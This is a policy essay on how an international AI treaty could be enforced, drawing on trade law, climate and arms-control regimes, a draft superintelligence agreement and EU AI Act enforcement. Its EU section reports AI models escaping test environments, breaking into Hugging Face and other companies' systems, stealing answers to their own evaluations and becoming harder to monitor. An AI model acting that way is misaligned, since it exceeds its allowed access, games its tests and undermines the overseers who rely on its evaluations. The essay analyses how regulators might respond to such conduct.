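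The *US-Shrimp* rulings show that judges would also look at how a measure is applied. The United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles as American boats had to. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim, under an exception for natural resources, but rejected the way the United States had applied it. The United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, demanded essentially the same methods as its own, and refused countries without a hearing or written reasons. It kept the ban but began to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well, gave countries a chance to respond and offered talks to the Asian states. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001.

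An AI treaty can satisfy these rulings if its drafters plan for them. The treaty should invite non-parties to join and let them prove that they meet the same standard by other means, as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol allows. Developers should get a hearing and reasons before a lasting ban. No WTO member has brought a case against the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, but Russia has already filed a complaint about the EU's carbon charge, which the EU imposed on its own, without a treaty.

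The security exception is broader but would be a worse legal basis for an AI treaty, because any member could cite it just as easily to keep out a safe foreign model. It lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, in connection with nuclear material, military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations. A government would certainly invoke it to defend something like the June order. In 2019 a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that judges may still check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 panels rejected American security claims for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members, so the rulings did not take effect.

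### Retaliation and the states that supply the technology

A country may retaliate against a trade restriction with one of its own, whether or not the law allows it. In 2012 the EU began charging foreign airlines for their carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. China held up orders for Airbus planes, and the US Congress authorised the government to forbid American airlines to pay the charge. Within a year the EU had suspended it for those flights. In October 2025, soon after the US had extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and motors. Each side suspended its new measures about a month later. Members of an AI body would need to agree in advance to share the losses from retaliation, or the first member to face it will probably drop the restriction.

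Trade measures are weakest against the countries that supply frontier models. If a group of importing states refused American models, their own companies would lose tools that competitors elsewhere still had, and the developers would keep their home market. The group could keep up its refusal longer if a compliant developer offered a model almost as good. Governments that want the option of refusing models should therefore avoid depending on a single supplier. The June shutdown is a second reason to avoid this.

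American developers depend on processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so those governments could in theory stop the growth of any AI company in the world. They are unlikely to use that power against the United States, because all three rely on it for their security. The EU's large market gives it more practical leverage, since companies that leave that market lose a substantial part of their revenue. Barbados could gain some of that leverage by adopting the EU's conditions of sale, because a developer that already met them in Europe would have little reason to refuse.

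## Loss of treaty rights and referral to the Security Council

An international body can take away something a state gets from membership, such as a vote, a quota or a share of a fund. If that fails, the body can refer the case to a stronger political body, usually the UN Security Council. Taking away a right is easy because nobody has to collect money or stop a shipment. But it pressures a state only if the state values the right and cannot escape by leaving the body.

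### How the Kyoto Protocol penalised excess emissions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave most industrialised countries an allowance of greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Countries that emitted less could sell their spare allowances to countries that emitted more. An "enforcement branch" of ten people ruled on breaches. Its members had legal experience and did not represent their governments.

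Under the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), a country that exceeds its emissions allowance has 1.3 tonnes deducted from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. It must submit a plan within three months for meeting its next target, and it cannot sell allowances until the protocol's enforcement branch restores that right.

Suppose a country has an allowance of 500 million tonnes and emits 510 million. According to UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, it has 100 days after the final review of its figures to buy 10 million tonnes of allowances from others. If it does not, it loses 13 million tonnes from its next allowance.

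The extra 30% works like interest of about 5.4% a year over five years. A country that expects allowances to become more than 23% cheaper can therefore save money by staying in breach and buying later. The price of one common type of Kyoto credit fell by more than 90% between mid-2011 and the end of 2012.

A bigger flaw is that the debt is only deducted from the country's allowance for the next period, which the country helps to negotiate. It can hold out for an extra 13 million tonnes to offset the debt. Governments also left the penalty rate for later periods to a future amendment. No third period followed the second, which ended in 2020, so an excess from the second period could not be deducted. The penalty's legal force was also doubtful, because the Protocol requires an amendment for any binding consequence and governments adopted these rules by an ordinary decision.

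The ban on selling has little effect on a country over its limit, since it has no spare allowances to sell.

The procedure was better than the penalty. A finding needed three-quarters of the votes, with majorities among the members from both industrialised and developing countries, so no government could block a finding about itself. A country could appeal only if it claimed that the branch had denied it due process. The decision stood during the appeal, and overturning it took three-quarters of the governments voting.

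### Six suspensions and Canada's exit

The enforcement branch did suspend countries from emissions trading, but for problems with their accounts rather than for their emissions. Greece was the first, in April 2008. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* describes unresolved problems with the staff and procedures that produced its emissions figures. Croatia, which was in a dispute over the size of its allowance, appealed and then withdrew the appeal in August 2011, according to the research institute IISD (2011). Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania also lost their trading rights because of weaknesses in their emissions records.

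| Country | Lost trading rights | Regained them |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 |
| Croatia | November 2009 | February 2012 |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 |
| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 |
| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 |

Most of these countries repaired their systems within a year. Several had a strong incentive because the collapse of their heavy industry after communism had left them with allowances to sell. Ukraine submitted a plan two months after its suspension and was trading again within five months, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* argues that the branch had no real power to impose sanctions. This criticism is too harsh for these cases, though it is accurate where a country simply emitted too much.

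The Kyoto Protocol's first period hardly tested its penalty, because the system had so much slack. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) reports that all 36 countries that fully took part were in compliance, though nine had emitted more than they promised and covered the excess with credits. Together the 36 beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but the paper attributes 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", surplus allowances that required no effort.

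Canada would have tested it. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced on 12 December 2011 that Canada was invoking its "legal right to formally withdraw", and complained that the Protocol set no targets for the United States or China (IISD, 2011). The official notice, United Nations' *Canada* (2011), gives 15 December 2012 as the effective date, 16 days before the first period ended. The enforcement branch never ruled on Canada's emissions.

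*Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, reports that Kent said leaving the protocol saved Canada $14 billion in penalties. But *Canada formally abandons Kyoto Protocol* (Curry and McCarthy, 2011) describes the $14 billion as the cost of buying credits abroad. That fits the protocol's rules better, since they contain no fines. Canada left to avoid the cost of complying, so a harsher penalty would only have given it another reason to leave.

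### The Paris Agreement's committee

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced this system with a committee that cannot punish anyone. The committee can ask a government why it missed a deadline, arrange a meeting and suggest where to get help. *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026), from the American think tank C2ES, counts 208 failures to meet procedural duties in 2025, about 59 of which were still pending in August 2026.

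New national climate plans were due in February 2025. UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) reports that 65 countries had filed plans by that autumn, when the committee held its first direct consultations, with four countries. A draft text from this year's climate summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), puts the number at 163 by 9 November 2026. The committee's letters and meetings probably helped, although many of those governments were just late and would have filed anyway. In July, Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that 12 countries had ignored repeated enquiries. The committee responded by inviting them to its next meeting.

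Such a committee suits governments that want to comply but lack staff. It cannot make an unwilling government comply, and it cannot act when a country files a plan but misses the target in it. Leniency does not guarantee that countries will stay in the treaty either, as the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

### Russia and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which also bans trade with non-parties, has a procedure for members that fail to comply. A committee of ten governments examines each case, and a meeting of all the parties decides on a response, which can range from financial help to the suspension of rights under the treaty.

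In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not stop producing CFCs by the deadline of 1 January 1996. Its economy had shrunk drastically and its factories had no money to convert. That December the parties adopted a decision over Russia's objection that supported international funding for the phase-out but tied it to Russia's progress and to complete data on what it produced and used. The decision also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, limiting them mainly to a few former Soviet neighbours.

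The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid for much of the conversion and checked with the committee before it released money. Donor governments later used a World Bank programme to pay Russian factories to close. Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late, and in the meantime smugglers sold Russian CFCs in the West.

The money probably mattered more than the export limits, because Russia lacked the means to comply and the factories closed once donors had paid. But the conditions on the money let donors stop paying if Russia hid its figures. An AI body could offer the same bargain to a state that hosts large data centres but has no inspectors, paying to train a regulator as long as the state opens the data centres to inspection. The offer would probably do little to influence the United States or China, which do not need the money.

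### Iran and the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. If its inspectors report a problem, its board of 35 governments votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement, and no member has a veto. The board can cut off the agency's help, recall equipment and recommend that the full membership suspend the state's rights, but its main power is to report the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, unless one of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) vetoes them.

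By November 2003 the agency had reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work for years. The board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, when it voted 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions but postponed the referral. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report the case to the Council. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed its first sanctions in December, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance and over three years after the agency's report.

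Iran continued to enrich uranium. It accepted strict limits only in 2015, after the United States and the EU had added much harsher sanctions on its oil and banks. The Security Council probably helped mainly by giving those measures legal and political cover.

The 2015 deal was designed so that a veto could not block the return of sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions, but any of the deal's main participants could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could use its veto, which normally protects the accused state, to block that vote and bring the sanctions back.

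The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, but did not immediately refer the case to the Council. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so nine days later. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, so inspectors could no longer check what had happened to its enriched uranium.

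Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of sanctions on 28 August. The sanctions resumed a month later, after a resolution to keep them lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China called this invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. They could not veto the return because the vote was on keeping the sanctions lifted, but nothing could make them enforce the sanctions.

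North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council was still able to impose sanctions because its authority comes from the UN Charter. But North Korea kept its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

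### Syria's lost votes

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can suspend a member's rights without going to the Security Council. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the member states suspended a member's rights for the first time. They voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to stop Syria from voting, standing for the executive council and holding office in the organisation.

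Losing treaty rights did not deprive Syria of anything it needed. Syria was still bound by the chemical weapons ban and still had to admit inspectors, but it kept obstructing them, and real cooperation began only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The Security Council was not a workable alternative, because in February 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks, and later that year Russia had used its vetoes to end a joint UN investigation.

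| Procedure | What the state can lose | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Future allowances and the right to sell them | Withdrawal, or no next period |
| Paris Agreement | Nothing | A state can ignore the committee |
| Montreal Protocol | Aid and trade rights | A state that needs neither |
| Nuclear agency | Membership rights, then whatever the Council sanctions | A veto, or members that ignore the sanctions |
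| Chemical weapons body | Votes and offices | A state that does not value them; a veto on anything stronger |

### What an AI body could take away

An AI body would have few benefits to withhold at first, so its founders would have to create some. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a world AI organisation, developing an idea China put forward in July 2025. The organisation would have a shared pool of computing power, a facility for evaluating frontier models and a fund for transferring technology to poorer countries. The essay presents these mainly as redistribution, but the organisation could also suspend a member's access to them.

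Shared computing power would matter most to the states that pose the least risk. A share of 2,000 H100 chips would be worth about $60 million at 2025 prices, which is nearly 1% of Barbados's annual economic output but too little to matter to an American developer. Suspending access could still influence a medium-sized country that hosts foreign data centres and wants to build its own AI industry.

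Evaluations are more promising as leverage if importing countries accept only models with the facility's certificate. A suspended state's developers would then lose sales. The body should still test that state's models and withhold only the certificate, because refusing to test a suspect model would leave everyone knowing less about it. For the same reason, it should never cut a member off from warnings about attacks.

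Access to frontier models is valuable almost everywhere, as the American shutdown of June 2026 showed. But the developers and their home states control that access, so the body could only ask them to withdraw it. Withdrawal would hurt hospitals and banks in the offending country, and the United States and China could use their own models.

Suspending a member's vote requires no resources. Votes would matter more to members of an AI body than they did to Syria if the body set the thresholds that a country's developers had to meet, because a suspended government would have no say while its rivals rewrote the rules. The vote may be the only membership right that both leading AI powers would miss, although neither would give up an important model to keep it.

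A deduction like Kyoto's would work badly for AI. Suppose a treaty gave each state a yearly allowance of training compute that doubled every six months to keep pace with the frontier. A state that used 110 units against an allowance of 100 would lose 13 units from the next year's 400, or about 3%. To take away 13%, the body would have to deduct 5.2 units for each unit of excess. Even then, the state would keep the model it had trained with the extra compute.

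The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, could each veto enforcement action after a referral to the Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. Referral might work against a smaller state with a secret data centre and no powerful allies, but its main effect on the leading powers would be to make them defend a veto in public.

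### Disputes under the draft superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed attempt to write such powers into an AI treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published the draft in November 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To prevent its creation, the treaty would put nearly all large groups of AI chips under inspection and apply the training limits mentioned earlier, monitoring training runs from 10^22 operations and banning those above 10^24.

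Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a breach notifies that member, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If that does not settle the matter, an Executive Council can examine the case. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the "protective actions" in Article XII.

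The draft's deadlines suit the speed of AI much better than the roughly 35 weeks that Kyoto's enforcement branch could take. But the Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Neither would have to step aside when accused, so each could block a finding about itself or a friendly state. Each could also block a surprise inspection, which needs the same consensus, and an inspected state could reject individual inspectors. The Council would therefore have real enforcement power over every member except the two most important ones.

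Scher and colleagues reply, correctly, that no agreement is viable without both powers, and their proposal lets each run its own intelligence effort to check on the other. If the Council deadlocked, however, the only enforcement left would be whatever each power was willing to do to the other on its own.

The draft handles permission to train much better. A run between the two thresholds can start only if American and Chinese inspectors both approve it, so a disagreement prevents the run. As with the return of sanctions under the Iran deal, a veto therefore favours restraint. A treaty could apply the same idea to breaches. For example, each member's right to receive new chips could lapse every six months unless the other members voted to renew it, so a state under suspicion could not protect itself with its own vote.

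### Letting states act on their own judgement

Article XII lets any member act alone if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. Such action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member must first try milder steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action.

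Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against such a threat whatever a treaty said, so the treaty should state when they may do so and set limits. They also think a rogue government is more likely to hold back if it knows the consequences. Both arguments have some merit. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would not wait for a committee's approval, and clear rules could prevent some miscalculations.

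The trigger is much too sensitive, though, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach 10^24 operations in about a month. A company could use that much computation to build an ordinary commercial model, and several existing models took more. Satellites may also fail to identify a site of that size, so an attacker might hit the wrong building.

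Letting each state judge for itself also increases the chance of a mistake. Suppose ten members are able to launch an attack, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless project is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will make this mistake is 40%. If three had to agree before any could attack, the chance that enough of them would be wrong is about 1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because states that share intelligence also share errors. In 2003, for example, the United States and Britain both went to war over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist.

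Article XII also has a weak legal basis. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII stretches self-defence to cover an unfinished computer program. It also applies to non-parties, whose rights a treaty cannot take away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then built a larger nuclear programme in secret.

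Reviewing an attack afterward would not restrain the strongest members, because the Executive Council decides by consensus and the United States or China could block criticism of its own attack. An attack may also end the inspections that would show whether it had worked, as in Iran.

A safer version would let a single state take only reversible steps, such as stopping its own chip exports or asking for an urgent inspection. Sabotage and force would need a decision by several states, not all from one alliance, and the treaty should leave the use of force to the Charter. A determined great power could still attack, but it could no longer claim that the other members had agreed in advance.

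### Leaving the treaty

Scher and colleagues take withdrawal more seriously than the Kyoto negotiators did. Under Article XV of their draft agreement, a state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. It can still be subject to protective actions after it leaves.

A state that left because it wanted to build a forbidden model would have little reason to give up its chips, and the draft acknowledges that penalties did not stop North Korea. It mentions stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or data centres located in third countries, which could seize them. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose chip licences, but warn that not all such hardware controls are ready for use. These arrangements would have to be in place before any state wanted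 to leave, and both powers would have to trust that a rival could not switch off their hospitals and armed forces in a crisis.

Simpler rules would at least close the route that Canada took. Notice of withdrawal should not stop a case already under way, and the state should still owe any penalty for its conduct as a member. The body should also stop deliveries of chips and other shared benefits on the day it receives the notice, not a year later. A state with its own chip industry could still leave, but one that depended on imports would have to decide whether the forbidden model was worth losing them.

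## Direct penalties on companies under the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can investigate a company that sells AI models in the EU, order it to make changes and fine it, all without asking its home government. A state can often block a penalty from an international body or leave the agreement, but a company can't block the Commission's penalties and can escape them only by leaving the EU market. By 6 December 2026, however, the Commission had used only its mildest power, which is to request information.

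National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it postponed most of the obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026. The procedural rules that the Commission adopted that July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), rely on the Act's original Articles 92, 93 and 101.

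### How a model comes under the strictest rules

Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will do so, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument.

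The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of its dataset and its number of registered users. This partly makes up for the weakness of counting operations, because an efficient model trained with relatively few operations can still qualify if the Commission notices it.

Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds some detail. For example, it gives developers five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

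### From an alert to a market restriction

Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. Panel members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. An alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission can act on an alert but does not have to, and it can also act without one. A treaty could improve on this by requiring the enforcing body to publish its reasons if it ignores an alert.

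The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so.

The July regulation lets evaluators get all the access that the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights and the servers that run it. METR, by contrast, had only the access that Anthropic allowed it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the developer to train its next model to pass the same tests. A developer can object to the Commission's choice of expert, but only on grounds such as a lack of independence.

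Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer take steps to comply with the Act's basic duties, or add safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses any of these requests. If the developer offers its own remedy instead, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

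In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Article 5 of the July regulation requires a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning the evidence points to a breach unless the developer rebuts it. Acting on weaker evidence makes sense if the ban is short, as in the earlier example of a two-week halt, but Article 5 sets no time limit.

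Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, denies access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, according to the regulation's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

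The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. The developer also hires and names in advance a few outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally read the whole file but may not share it with the developer. An international panel could use the same arrangement for evidence that contains a rival laboratory's secrets.

The Commission both investigates and decides cases, so it has a motive to confirm its own suspicions. As a safeguard, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase its fines. An international body without such a court would have an even greater need for a separate panel to decide cases.

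### Why losing the market can cost more than the fine

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

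Withdrawal can quickly cost more, depending on how much the developer sells in the EU. For the developer with €20 billion of turnover, if all its EU sales came from the withdrawn model:

| EU share of sales | EU sales per year | Days until lost sales reach €600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €2 billion | 110 |
| 20% | €4 billion | 55 |
| 30% | €6 billion | 37 |

Lost sales somewhat overstate a developer's loss, because a developer that serves fewer customers also pays for less computing power. If these savings equaled half the lost revenue, each of these periods would double. But customers who move to a competitor during a two-month withdrawal may never return, and a fine does not drive customers away in the same way.

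The weakness is that only a fine enforces the withdrawal. If the developer with €4 billion of EU sales refused to withdraw its model and paid the maximum fine, it would still have €3.4 billion of that year's EU revenue. The Commission could probably fine it again if it kept refusing, and large customers might drop the model anyway. Even so, a new agreement should let regulators order cloud providers and business customers to stop using a model, so that its removal does not depend on the developer.

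Developers can also comply with an order to withdraw a model without becoming safer. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a company can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. Pandit suggests that regulators could require measures such as disconnecting a model from the internet until the developer fixes the problem. That would address the cause of the summer's incidents more directly than a fine.

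### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's powers began just after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. The models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins of its own soon afterwards.

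The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked how they protect their models, whether they allow outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Providers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build products on the models.

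The Commission's tone became harsher in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

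OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The scientific panel later contributed questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

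Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months, the Commission had therefore requested information under Article 91 but had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

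The easiest case to prove may be a less publicised one about a missing report. Soares writes that in May, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. The Commission could show that the report was missing without estimating how dangerous the models were. OpenAI could object that the Commission had no power to impose fines in May, but that defence would be weaker if the report was still missing after 2 August, when fines became possible.

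### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Some lawyers argue that the tests involved in the incidents at Hugging Face and the other organisations fall outside the Commission's powers, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

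According to Soares, the Commission replies that a developer's duties begin when a model's main training run starts and last for the rest of the model's life. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, because a model that can hack into other companies is dangerous before anyone buys it. But the wording of Article 2 favours the developers, at least for unreleased models. That wording gives much less protection to a company that tests a model already on sale, so part of the case could depend on the release dates. The drafters of an international agreement can avoid the dispute by attaching duties to training and internal use as well as to sale.

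If the Act does apply, a developer could not defend itself merely by saying it did not intend the model to escape. Article 101 covers negligence, so the Commission would look at what the developer had done to prevent an escape, such as cutting off internet access or monitoring the logs during the test.

### What a world body would lack

The EU's member states gave it these powers by treaty. An EU regulation binds companies directly in all 27 countries, so it does not have to go through national parliaments, a step that slows most international bodies. If a company does not pay a fine, national authorities can enforce the Commission's decision against its assets. Governments are used to this, because the Commission has fined companies under competition law since the 1960s. No worldwide organisation has similar authority over private companies in general, and governments would be reluctant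 to grant it over an industry they consider vital to their security.

The EU's courts are just as hard to reproduce. Companies can challenge the Commission before judges whose rulings every member state must follow, which makes governments more willing to accept the Commission's powers. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has no members left to hear appeals, which shows how easily a worldwide tribunal can stop functioning.

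However, a court cannot make foreign companies want to stay in a market. The EU has about 450 million people and many large business customers, so few developers would leave to avoid an investigation. It also has an annual budget of nearly €200 billion, which can pay for inspectors, computing power and long lawsuits, while the UN's AI panel has to work within existing resources.

Other countries could use the Commission's findings more easily than they could replicate its powers. Barbados, for example, could pass a law that automatically suspends sales of any model the Commission has restricted. It would need few inspectors of its own, but it would have no vote on the Commission's decisions and would repeat its mistakes. A small state should therefore keep the right to make exceptions, such as for a model its hospitals need.

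### Few inspectors and late reports

Critics doubt that the AI Office can supervise frontier developers with its present staff. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that 40 people across the office work on AI safety. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not appear to match its tasks. The AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

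The Commission can now compel access, which solves part of the problem, and it can hire outside experts. But before it appoints an expert, it must consider any contract that person has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it reduces the number of available experts, because many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked with the companies that build them. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs more political backing, resources and expertise, and he seems to be right.

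The office also depends on companies to tell it what has happened. Benifei complained about the Hugging Face attack, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog", although Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI did notify the EU. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaign groups including CeSIA and researchers including Stuart Russell note that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

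Even with enough evidence, a full case may take too long. The Commission opened its case against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. At the rate METR measured, the time horizon of AI models would grow about a hundredfold in that time. A fine after a similar delay would concern a model that was long obsolete. It could still punish the company and warn others, but only interim measures could protect people from the model.

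### Foreign pressure and open weights

Most of the companies the Commission supervises are American, and the US government has objected to earlier EU penalties. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. The Commission still fined X €120 million that December. The United States then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

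The Commission has thus shown that it will fine American companies even when threatened. Removing a leading AI model from the market would be harder, because European companies and ministries would lose access to it and Europe has no equally good alternative. The Commission may therefore prefer a fine or a binding commitment even when withdrawal would do more for safety.

Penalties are also hard to enforce against developers of open-weight models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which developers ranked above two leading American models on a coding leaderboard. The Act's rules on systemic risk also cover models that are free to download. But a withdrawal order, like a trade ban, cannot remove copies that people already have, and it costs a developer little if it earns almost nothing in Europe.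 Collecting a fine would also be difficult if the company had no assets there.

The Commission can do most about such a model before its release. A developer that knows during training that the model will cross the threshold must submit the Article 52 notice while training is under way. The Commission could then use an interim measure to stop the developer from publishing the weights in the EU. The developer could still publish them elsewhere, and Europeans could download them, so the Commission would need the cooperation of the developer's home government to keep the model out of the EU.

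## Choosing and ordering the consequences

Russia broke the Montreal Protocol because it lacked money, while Canada left the Kyoto Protocol to avoid the cost of complying. An AI body would face both kinds of breach. Whether it should begin with help or a penalty depends largely on which kind is more common.

### Why states comply

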